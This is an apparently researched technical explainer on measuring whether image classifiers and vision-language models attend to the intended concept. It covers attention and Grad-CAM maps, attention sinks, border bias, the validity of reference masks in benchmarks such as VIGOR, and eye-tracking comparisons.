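# Measuring whether a model's attention matches the intended concept

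## What an attention-alignment score is meant to measure

An attention-alignment score is meant to measure how closely the parts of an image that a model relies on match the part that shows the intended concept, which is what the designers want the model to base its answer on. Researchers compute these scores for image classifiers and for language models that accept images, usually because they suspect that a model gets right answers for the wrong reasons, such as relying on a spurious cue (a feature that merely correlates with the right answer in the training data).

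In the standard example, a classifier has to label the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. Most photographs of gulls have water in them and most photographs of woodpeckers have trees, so a classifier could do well by recognising water and ignoring the bird. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. A standard network trained on these images averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background it reached 60.0%, where random guessing would give 50%.

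The average hides the failure because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each of the four groups by its share of the training set. A test set from the same source as the training data would give roughly the same weights. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1.2%, show a waterbird on land. Accuracy on a group that small can be 60% and lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

Breaking accuracy down by group exposes the problem, but only if someone already suspects the background and labels it in every test image. It also doesn't identify the cause. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three faults that could produce the same gap in accuracy. The model may use the whole background. It may use one object in the background, such as a boat that appears in the water scenes. Or it may correctly use the bird but have learned cues that don't generalize,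 for instance because the landbirds over water happen to be in flight and look smaller. New backgrounds would probably fix the first two faults but do little for the third.

### The measurement in three steps

An attention-alignment score measures how much an attention map or attribution map overlaps the reference region, which is the part of the image marked as showing the intended concept. Both kinds of map are grids of numbers laid over the image. An attention map consists of weights that the model computes while producing its answer. An attribution map estimates from outside the model how much each part of the image contributed to the answer, commonly by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The score might be the share of the map's weight that falls inside the reference region, or a yes or no for whether the map's highest point falls there.

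In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan followed these steps in a case where they already knew the right answer. They added a small coloured square to the top left corner of images of handwritten digits. In one training set each digit had its own colour (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), and in the other the colours were random. On test images where colour and digit matched, the classifier trained with matching colours scored 99.6% and the one trained with random colours scored 98.1%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the wrong one. When the test colours were random, the classifier trained with matching colours fell to 46.1%.

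The overlap scores distinguished the two classifiers without that extra test. Bang and colleagues computed gradient-based maps and used the digit's pixels as the reference region. The highest point of the map lay on the digit in 69.9% of images for the sound classifier and in 4.8% for the other, a difference that reveals a problem even to someone who doesn't know about the coloured square. The second classifier's maps peaked inside that square in 93.7% of images.

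This was a favourable case, though, because the experimenters put the cue in a corner, away from the digit, so that the two could be distinguished on a map. Even so, the sound classifier's maps peaked outside the digit in about 30% of images, although the digit was the only thing it could use. None of those peaks fell in the square, so they must have been on the blank background, perhaps because the absence of a stroke helps to distinguish a 3 from an 8. A sound model can therefore score well below 100%. On Waterbirds, Serianni and colleagues also found less overlap with the bird in models trained on more skewed data.

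### What "looking" means inside a model

Many current image models are transformers, a type of network first built for text. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, units of input that it represents as vectors, or lists of numbers. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that nearly the same architecture can process images. They cut an image into square patches, converted each patch's pixels into a vector, added information about the patch's position, and then treated the patches like words. An image of H by W pixels yields HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image cut into 16 by 16 patches becomes a sequence of 196 patches.

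Tokens then exchange information through attention. For a token i, the model computes a relevance score eᵢⱼ for each token j that it can draw on, and converts the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

These attention weights are positive and sum to one. The model uses them to form a weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors, zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, and passes the result on. An attention map shows the weights from one token to all the image patches, arranged by patch position. A large model has several sets of weights in each of its many layers, so there are hundreds of candidate maps for one image. Saying that a model "looks" at a patch means that the patch has a high weight in such a sum, which does not necessarily mean that the answer depends on the patch.

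A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. A vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, a small network merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, and a large language model processes these tokens with the text and generates the output. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the preceding model, the image vectors go into the language model's context alongside the words, and the model attends to both in the same way. Researchers can therefore read off the attention weight from the word "bird" in the text to each visual token.

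The resulting maps are coarse. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a 56-by-56-pixel square, which could contain an entire distant bird.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, used attention maps of this kind to test 26 open vision-language models for what they call double correctness, which requires both the output and the image evidence behind it to be right. They gave every model the same description of each image, took the attention from each concept word to the visual tokens, and compared it with a marked region for that concept. The best model's attention peaked inside the region 38.7% of the time, against 5.7% for random maps. They conclude that current models only partly attend to what they mention. Whether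 that conclusion holds depends on how well attention reflects the evidence a model uses.

### Where the scores came from

The measurements date from 2016, and their first users had other purposes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, wanted to improve captions. They defined attention correctness as the sum of the attention weights inside the region a word describes. A captioning network that had learned its attention without guidance averaged 0.38, while attention spread evenly over the image would have scored 0.32. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, asked whether networks attend to the same parts of an image as people do. They showed people a blurred image with a question and its answer, had them sharpen only the parts needed to answer, and correlated the resulting maps with the attention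 of question-answering networks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a map lies on an object of the named category. They built it to compare ways of making maps, and deliberately excluded the classifier's accuracy.

The pointing game counted a miss against the map-making method, whereas an attention-alignment score counts it against the model. Bang and colleagues state that they adopted metrics others had designed for examining single decisions and for judging map-making methods. The arithmetic is the same in both uses, and the number alone cannot show whether the map or the model is at fault. Zhang and colleagues interpreted their own results both ways. They listed it as a failure of the attention when the map for "sink" landed on the faucet, but when the map for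 "father" settled mostly on a child, they took it as a sign of what the classifier had learned about fathers. Both interpretations may be right, but an overlap score would record a miss in each case.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how well it convinces people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A map is more plausible the more it agrees with what people expect the model to use, and more faithful the more it agrees with what the model does use.

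In the study by Das and colleagues, maps that contained no information about the networks being tested matched human attention maps better than the networks' own attention did. These maps came from a saliency model, a program that predicts where people's eyes land when they view a picture freely. It had no access to the question and no connection with the networks that answered it. On the full set of human maps, the saliency maps had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the human maps, compared with 0.26 for the best network's attention and 0.62 between two people's maps. Much of this agreement came from a shared preference for the middle of the picture. After Das and colleagues removed the human maps that resembled a central blob, the saliency maps' correlation dropped to −0.06 and the best network's to 0.11.

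Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any evaluation that relies on human labels drifts toward measuring plausibility, because people label what the model ought to do. A reference region is such a label. This does not invalidate attention-alignment scores, which are meant to compare a model with human expectations and so need some statement of them, but the map's faithfulness has to be established separately. If the map is faithful, low overlap is evidence that the model uses the wrong part of the image. But low overlap may only mean that the map is bad if nobody has checked its faithfulness, and high overlap is then not strong evidence that the model uses the right part.

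The choice of map in *VIGOR* shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness can be confused. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of extracting a map and made attention their main one because it agreed best with the reference regions, which selects for plausibility. If a model relies on the wrong regions, a faithful map would agree poorly with the reference and be passed over for a less faithful one. The choice is still defensible as a way of giving the models the benefit of the doubt, and their scores were low anyway. But it cannot establish that attention shows the evidence a model uses. There is also no agreed test for this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, since researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the substitutes they use can lead to different conclusions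 on different tasks and models.

### From where the model looks to what it uses there

Serianni and colleagues point out that even a faithful map shows only positions, not shape, colour or texture, so it cannot distinguish two features in the same place. Suppose a classifier meant to detect blond hair in portraits has learned to respond to long or wavy hair instead, because the two went together in its training data. Its map and the reference region will both cover the hair, so they will overlap closely. Similarly, the bird classifier that goes wrong on birds in flight uses the right region but relies on the wrong feature of the bird.

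Some researchers therefore also try to identify what the model responded to in the region. They can cut out or highlight the attended part of the image and have a vision-language model describe it, which gives a region caption. They can also score the region's similarity to a phrase such as "a gull" or "open water".

The usual tool for comparing an image region with a phrase is CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and texts into vectors that can be compared with each other. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each training step used a batch of N pairs, and training raised the cosine between the vectors of each true pair and lowered it for the N² − N false combinations. The cosine of two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in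 the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, a picture of a gull should have a higher cosine with "a gull" than with "a woodpecker", even though CLIP was not trained on those categories as such. To test the bird classifier, we would crop the region where its map is high and check whether the crop has a higher cosine with the phrase for the bird or the phrase for the water.

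Such a check can catch a map that highlights the lake, but it may not close the gap it was introduced for. The caption or cosine comes from a second model, which receives the crop and nothing from inside the classifier. Two bird classifiers with the same map will therefore get the same caption, say "a white gull with a yellow beak", even if one uses the beak and the other only the white. Jacovi and Goldberg made a related point about systems that attach a separate text generator to a model and train it on explanations written by people. They noted that the output tends to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful.

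## Extracting a map of where the model looks

The weights in an attention map come from the relevance scores eᵢⱼ, each of which is a product of two vectors. The model computes a query vector qᵢ for the token that gathers information and a key vector kⱼ for each token it can draw on, so the score is

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. Each attention head has its own learned matrices for computing queries, keys and the value vectors vⱼ that the weights multiply. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so a single word has 1,152 maps of the same image. A language model also works from left to right, which means that a token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. A word has a map only if the image came before it.

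Researchers usually rescale the attention weights on the image to sum to one, which hides how little of the total attention the image receives. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) that a single position in the text took 57% of the attention from the question's words in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The grid then has to match the reference region, which people usually mark in pixels. In *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) enlarge the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. The result looks smooth, but some weight moves across token boundaries. If one token has all the weight, about 44% of it ends up outside that token's square. Serianni and colleagues instead shrink the reference region to the size of the map, which blurs the region's outline but leaves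 the map unchanged. Neither method adds detail. If a token covers 56 by 56 pixels, as in Gemma 3, and a bird's beak is 10 pixels across, a map with all its weight on the right token still puts only about 3% of it on the beak.

### Choosing the word, the heads and the layer

The choice of token affects which heads are selected. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they sent to a known target and kept the top 100. Their images were strips of six comic panels or photographs, and their prompts either asked about a numbered panel or named an object to find. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the generated answer. When they changed only this source, a median of 49 heads stayed in the top 100. Changing the type of question kept 55, and swapping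 comics for photographs kept 84. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, so sampling noise explains very little of the difference. Two published methods for finding heads that follow the relevant region, one of them for "gaze heads", shared only 2 of their top 20.

A model's alignment score also depends on which heads are measured, even when the text is fixed. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) average the attention over all the tokens in a reasoning step and keep two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B. They chose those two because the overlap between their attention and the objects mentioned correlated best with correct answers. In a fine-tuned copy of the model, tested on a fixed set of reasoning texts, 46% of the two heads' image attention fell inside the regions mentioned, compared with an average of 61% across all heads in the layer.

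Layers differ more systematically. *SAGE* (2026) compared maps for different prompts on the same image and found that attention in the early and final layers fell on nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changed with it. Zhang, Martin and colleagues accordingly average two layers near the middle to find the object in question. Chen, Tan and Shen use the last layer, which seems a poor choice on this evidence, although they subtract part of the common pattern, as described below.

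Most researchers average over heads, but averaging within a layer ignores what happened in the layers before it. By layer 20, a patch's vector contains information gathered from other patches, so a high weight on that patch may reflect something elsewhere in the image. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace this mixing. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, adds the identity matrix I because each token also carries its own vector forward, and multiplies the results through the layers:

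R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁, with Ã = ½(A + I)

Rollout is not clearly better in practice. Chen, Tan and Shen compared rollout over the last three layers of Qwen2-VL-7B with their own averaged last-layer maps, taking both from answer tokens. On images with marked object parts, rollout put 2.5% of its weight on the right part, and the averaged maps put 5.0%. On images with marked whole objects, rollout scored 6.0% and the averaged maps 4.4%.

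Both kinds of map also leave out the value vectors, so they can highlight a token that has a large weight but a tiny value vector and contributes almost nothing to the sum. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) includes the values by multiplying each patch's attention weight by its value vector, applying the head's output matrices, and taking the dot product with the vector of a phrase such as "beak". Summed over patches, heads and layers, these numbers give CLIP's similarity between the image and the phrase, apart from a remainder from other parts of the network. The map therefore shows how much each patch contributes to the output, which is closer to what an attention-alignment score needs. However, it assigns each contribution to the patch where the information was at that layer, and the information may have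 come from a different patch.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the output and works back. They designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of image model that slides small learned filters over the image. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of grids, or channels, each of which shows how strongly some pattern is present at each position. Call the channels Aᵏ and the score for a class y. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of y with respect to every value in every channel, which is how much y would change if that value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the Z positions in a channel to get one weight per channel:

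wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Finally it adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

mapᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

High values mark places with patterns that raise the class score. One image therefore has separate maps for "waterbird" and "landbird", whereas an attention map is tied to a token rather than a class. Because the averaging gives a channel the same weight everywhere, a pattern that affects the class score in only one place will show up in the map wherever it occurs.

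Setting negative values to zero causes trouble with yes/no attributes. A classifier for blond hair may have a single output s, positive for yes and negative for no, and the gradient of s marks evidence for yes even when the answer is no. Suppose one channel responds to dark hair and has a weight of −0.5. On a portrait of someone with dark hair, that channel is the reason the classifier answers no, but its contribution is negative, so standard Grad-CAM sets it to zero. Serianni and colleagues take the gradient of |s| instead. When s is negative, this reverses the sign of every channel weight, so the dark-hair channel gets +0.5 and appears on the map. They show that the change is equivalent to giving the classifier separate outputs for yes and no and using whichever is higher. Without it, they would have had usable maps only for portraits classified as blond.

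### Attention sinks and registers

The highest values in an attention map often have nothing to do with the question. An attention sink is a token that receives high attention regardless of its content or the question. Sinks also occur in text, typically at the first token. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is useful. A common explanation for sinks is that models learn to put this weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. *See What You Are Told* (2025) linked image sinks to the same mechanism. It found that irrelevant image tokens with high attention had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the language model's start token.

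Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured how much attention sink tokens receive on V*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the target and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention. At the layer where sinks were strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B had about four per image, which together received 66% of the attention on the image. Seven of the ten models tested had strong sinks.

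The key of an image sink points in almost the same direction as the key of the text token that attracts the most attention. To remove the sinks, they set each sink key's component in that direction to the image's median and changed nothing else. Before the edit, the highest point of Qwen3-VL-8B's map never fell in the target box. Afterwards, it did in 47% of images, while accuracy stayed at 73% and 99% of the answers were unchanged. The procedure does not use the target box, so it does not guarantee this improvement. The sinks' share of attention went back to the text rather than to the target, which became the highest point only because the sinks were gone.

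This is a serious problem for attention-alignment scores. The model gave practically the same answers before and after the edit, but its pointing game score would have risen from 0% to 47%. The problem also affects any later step that uses the map. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues cropped the region with the most attention, the crop missed the target in 78% of cases with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one.

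Cleaning does not work for every model. After the same edit, the highest point fell in the target in 72% of images for InternVL3.5-8B but 16% for Pixtral-12B. In the four models where the edit worked, the sinks had held 29% to 77% of the image attention at the peak layer but supplied 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output, because their value vectors were small. Most of Gemma 4's layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens and cannot reach the text sink, so image tokens act as sinks instead, and their value vectors are of ordinary size. Removing them from Gemma-4-12B changed the output without cleaning up the map. A researcher therefore has to check that a model's sinks contribute little to its attention output before deleting them from a map.

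Image encoders have a related fault. Many of them add a class token, which gathers information about the whole image, and researchers use its attention as the map. Darcet and colleagues found that some patches in uniform background areas acquire unusually long vectors and attract much of this attention, as Jiang, Dravid and colleagues recount in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). These patches lose information about their own pixels and store information about the whole image instead. To fix this, Darcet and colleagues retrained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, where it could store that information.

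Jiang and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only one of these outlier patches from the encoder DINOv2 identified the image's category 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a patch from the centre of the image. A bright spot on empty sky may therefore mark a patch from which the model gets information about the bird. They also traced the outliers in a version of CLIP to fewer than ten neurons. Moving these neurons' activity to an added token removed the spots without retraining and left classification accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the stored information.

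Adding registers to the encoder may not clean up the attention maps of a full vision-language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely ignores the encoder's outlier patches and has its own sinks at other image tokens, whose vectors are nearly the same in every image. Results from Zhang, Martin and colleagues also suggest that sinks depend on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and sinks held 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other.

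Even within an encoder, removing the long vectors may not be enough. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, made a map from the cosine between each patch's vector and the class token's. The map's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a convolutional network. Deleting more than half of the patches from the input, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy, while deleting the lowest-scoring ones reduced it sharply. They conclude that the model spreads information about the object into background patches and uses it from there. A similarity map is not an attention map, but this is a clear example of a map that scores unimportant pixels above important ones.

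### The pull of the border

Some of the misplaced attention follows a regular pattern. Berger and colleagues gave four vision-language models 1,800 pairs of images and questions and measured what they call enrichment, a region's share of the image attention divided by its share of the patches. A value of 1 means the region receives attention in proportion to its size. For comparison, they computed the same statistic from boxes that people drew around the parts needed to answer each question.

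| | Border ring | Rest of image | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

The bias is modest over the whole outer ring. InternVL3.5-8B uses a 16 by 16 grid, so the ring contains 60 of the 256 patches, or 23%. An enrichment of 1.18 means these patches get about 28% of the attention. The bias is much stronger at the corners. Attention sinks probably explain part of this, but the measurement does not separate them from a general preference for the edge.

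The human boxes have the opposite bias, so overlap scores will tend to be low even for a model that uses the right object. Berger and colleagues note that the patch with the most attention usually falls outside the relevant region for this reason. Using evenly spread attention as a baseline does not correct for the model's bias toward the corners. A fairer baseline would be the same model's average map over many other images and questions, which shares that bias.

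### Reading the map from the prompt

In June 2026, Chen, Tan and Shen proposed taking maps from words in the prompt instead of the answer. They argue that an answer token's attention depends on everything the model has already generated, so the same word can have different maps for the same image after different sentences. In their example, the map for "neck" in an answer about a duck highlights the wing. They put the target phrase directly after the image, average the last layer's heads, and subtract the mean map of the two neighbouring marker tokens, such as those for the start and end of the image. They then set negative values to zero. The marker tokens carry almost no meaning, so their maps should contain mainly the common bias.

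They score the result with two measures. The target–global ratio (TGR) is the share of the map's weight that falls on the target. The target–dominant ratio (TDR) divides the weight on the target by the weight on the foreground object, which a background-removal program picks out. The table gives both as percentages, for maps from prompt and answer tokens. PartImageNet has outlines of object parts, and RefCOCO has boxes for objects that a phrase describes.

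| | TGR, prompt | TGR, answer | TDR, prompt | TDR, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, PartImageNet | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PartImageNet | 9.7 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PartImageNet | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, RefCOCO | 15.8 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO | 9.0 | 5.8 | – | – |

Prompt tokens did better than answer tokens in most comparisons, and by a wide margin for Qwen2-VL-7B. But the subtraction seems to matter more than the switch to prompt tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leaving out the subtraction reduced the TGR from 7.6% to 4.3% on PartImageNet and from 9.0% to 3.3% on RefCOCO. On both datasets, this was worse than going back to answer tokens.

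The absolute numbers should also be treated with caution. Chen, Tan and Shen kept only images where the foreground contains the whole target, so the TDR has the same numerator as the TGR and a denominator that cannot be larger. The TDR should therefore never be lower than the TGR on the same map, but it is lower in five of the six pairs above, so some step in the calculation must differ from the definitions.

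A prompt-side map shows which part of the image the model associates with a phrase the researcher supplied, which may not be the part it uses to answer. A model could match "bird" to the correct region perfectly and still base its answer on the water.

### Checking that a map depends on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a minimal test for maps, which replaces a model's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the model learned. A second test compares maps from a normally trained model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the tests showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two gradient methods that had scored well on other measures, were independent of the model's weights and training data.

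Later work made this verdict less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Other papers applied the tests to new kinds of model, such as object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). The weight test is still used for transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it using both rank correlation and Pearson correlation to compare maps, and the maps looked more alike under Pearson correlation.

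Passing the weight-randomisation test is weak evidence, because a map that consists mostly of image sinks could also pass. These sinks depend on directions that the language model has learned for its keys, so randomising the weights would probably remove them and change the map.

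## Choosing the region that stands for the concept

An overlap score is only as good as the reference region researchers compare the attention map with. They take that region from boxes or outlines people draw, records of where people look, or the output of other models, and each source introduces different errors.

### Boxes and outlines

A box is the easiest region to draw. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defends box-based scores by arguing that boxes clearly separate the features that probably matter from those that don't. Boxes separate them poorly when the object doesn't fill its box. A circle fills 79% of its box, and a diagonal rod ten times as long as it is wide fills about 17%, with background filling the rest. In Waterbirds, the box around a gull at sea contains water, so a classifier that relies on the water can still score a hit by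 attending to a corner of the box.

*Restricting the Flow* (2020) acknowledges this problem and tests only on images where the box covers less than 33% of the picture. This excludes close-ups, where almost any map would score well, but it doesn't remove the background from the remaining boxes. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) found that placing the same central box on every ImageNet photograph, regardless of its content, gave a localisation error of 46.3%, less than five percentage points worse than the 41.7% for a gradient map.

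An outline leaves out the background, but someone has to decide where the concept ends. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a model that outlines whatever a short phrase names. They point out that "mirror" may or may not include the frame, and that "mouse" may mean an animal or a device. For part of their test set, three people annotated each phrase, and a prediction was compared with whichever annotation it matched best. Even with this lenient comparison, they report that humans scored 77.0 out of 100 at locating the named objects.

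Some of this disagreement is systematic. Two extra annotators retraced about 500 tree crowns for *SelvaMask* (2026), a dataset of tropical trees seen from above. Annotators agreed less on smaller crowns, and some consistently favoured smaller crowns while others favoured larger ones. If one person draws all the outlines, adding images will not average out such a bias.

A few misplaced pixels matter little when the attention map is coarse. Whether the region includes the mirror's frame matters much more, because a map that peaks on the frame will count as a hit if the annotator included the frame and a miss if not.

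### Regions proposed by other models

People rarely outline colours, textures or relations, so researchers use software to mark them. The VIGOR benchmark relies heavily on such software. Chen and colleagues started with 21,352 candidate words and phrases from existing datasets and captions, and had three language models vote on which to keep. After a final clean-up, they had 3,011 concepts on four levels: primitive (colours, edges and curves), intermediate (textures, materials and shapes), object (objects and their parts) and scene (actions and spatial relations). Even the requirement that a concept be visible was hard to define. The paper gives "happy" as an example of a word to remove, but Chen and colleagues instructed the language models to keep it because facial expressions are visible.

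They then used GPT-5.4 to find visible concepts missing from the existing labels. They selected the 1,000 images with the most concepts, so the benchmark favours crowded scenes.

Of the benchmark's 31,433 masks, 18,038 come from existing annotations. For the other 13,395, Chen and colleagues used five tools to propose candidates. Three are segmentation tools, including SAM 3, which scored 65.9 on the test where people scored 77.0. The other two turn a model's internal maps into masks. One uses a relevance map from CLIP, and the other averages the attention maps of three vision-language models and keeps the pixels above a threshold. Three verifier models (Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) received the candidates drawn over the image, and each either chose one or rejected them all. A candidate entered the benchmark if at least two verifiers chose it.

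This rule is laxer than it sounds, although Chen and colleagues call it conservative. Three verifiers choosing at random among five masks and a rejection would pass a mask 37% of the time. The real verifiers agreed somewhat more often than chance. Two verifiers made the same choice in 27% to 45% of cases, depending on the pair, compared with 17% for random choice. All three agreed in 18% of cases. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since two tools can propose nearly identical masks.

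Three people then rated 500 of the panel's verdicts, and 82.6% of their ratings were positive. The verdicts included rejections, so this figure is not exactly the share of good masks. The precision and recall reported for each reviewer imply that the sample contained 263 accepted masks and 237 rejected ones. The table shows how many of the accepted masks each reviewer endorsed.

| Level | Accepted masks in sample | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
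|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | 46 | 65% | 67% | 91% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 70% | 78% | 83% |
| Object | 178 | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Scene | 16 | 88% | 69% | 81% |

The object masks did well in review. For colours, edges and curves, two reviewers rejected about a third of the accepted masks and the other rejected only 9%, so people disagree about what a correct mask is. The check on actions and relations covered only 16 accepted masks, although the benchmark contains 4,363 masks at that level.

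The reviewers also judged finished masks instead of drawing their own, which may have made them more lenient. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 study in which people labelled words with their parts of speech. Agreement was 92.8% when they started from scratch and 96.5% when they reviewed a program's output. The effect may differ in size for images, but reviewing finished work is common. For example, *Conversational Image Segmentation* (Sahoo and Gkioxari, 2026) has people accept or reject machine-generated examples with a single click.

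### Is VIGOR circular?

Some of VIGOR's verifiers belong to the same families as the models it tests, so those models might be helping to determine the masks they are scored against. Chen and colleagues reply that the verifiers only choose among masks proposed independently, and that a vote among three limits the influence of any one family.

The point about voting holds up fairly well. InternVL3.5-8B is one of the tested models, but it had the least influence of the three verifiers. Based on the published agreement rates, it was in the majority in about 61% of the votes that produced one, compared with 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 80% for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

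The claim of independence is weaker. To propose a mask from attention, Chen and colleagues give a model a short caption that names the concept, then average the attention from the concept's name to the image over all layers and heads. They compute the tested maps the same way. GLM-4.6V-Flash also supplies one of the averaged maps used to propose masks, then votes on the resulting mask. None of the three models that supply these maps is among those tested, but different models can share faults, such as a bias toward the image border. If such a fault affects a reference mask, it will raise the score of any tested model that shares it.

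Attention-based proposals supplied a larger share of the masks for primitive concepts than for the other levels. If those masks favour attention maps, the maps should do unusually well on primitive concepts, and they do. When measured by attention, 25 of 26 models matched the reference better on primitive concepts than on objects, compared with only 5 of 23 when measured by Grad-CAM. This isn't proof, because attention may simply be better at finding colours and edges. Rescoring the models without the attention-derived masks would help to settle the question. The effect on the overall scores must be small, since primitive concepts account for only 6% of the masks.

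### Where people look

With eye tracking, nobody has to decide where a concept ends, because the map records where viewers looked. However, two people looking at the same picture produce different maps. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. Of these people, 22 described the scene (the Describe task), and the other 27 chose a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to (the Social task). The average rank correlation between two viewers' maps of the same picture was only 0.248 in the Describe task and 0.272 in the Social task.

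Christian and colleagues treat these values as the human upper bound and report each model's score as a percentage of them, but a model can in principle score much higher. Suppose that each viewer's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise. Noise affects both maps when we compare two viewers, but only one when we compare a viewer with a noise-free map. A map that captured the shared pattern perfectly would then correlate at about √0.272 = 0.52 with each viewer in the Social task, roughly twice the reported upper bound. A model that scores near 100% therefore predicts a viewer's gaze about as well as one other viewer's map does, and may still miss much of what viewers have in common.

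Maps made without a model can also get close to 100%. The table compares two of these maps with two large vision-language models and the most closely aligned of the four captioning models that Christian and colleagues trained. The centre map is the average of where people looked in the other 199 images, so it contains no information about the image being scored. The "adjusted" columns show what remains after controlling for the centre map.

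| % of human upper bound | Social | Social, adjusted | Describe | Describe, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |
| Centre map | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Outlines of the people | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |

The best trained model's attention was also almost uniform, effectively spread over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The model ranked the patches in roughly the right order but gave them all nearly equal weight. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse attention maps may benefit from how people explore a picture. A viewer has to look around to find out what is there, whereas the model receives every patch at once.

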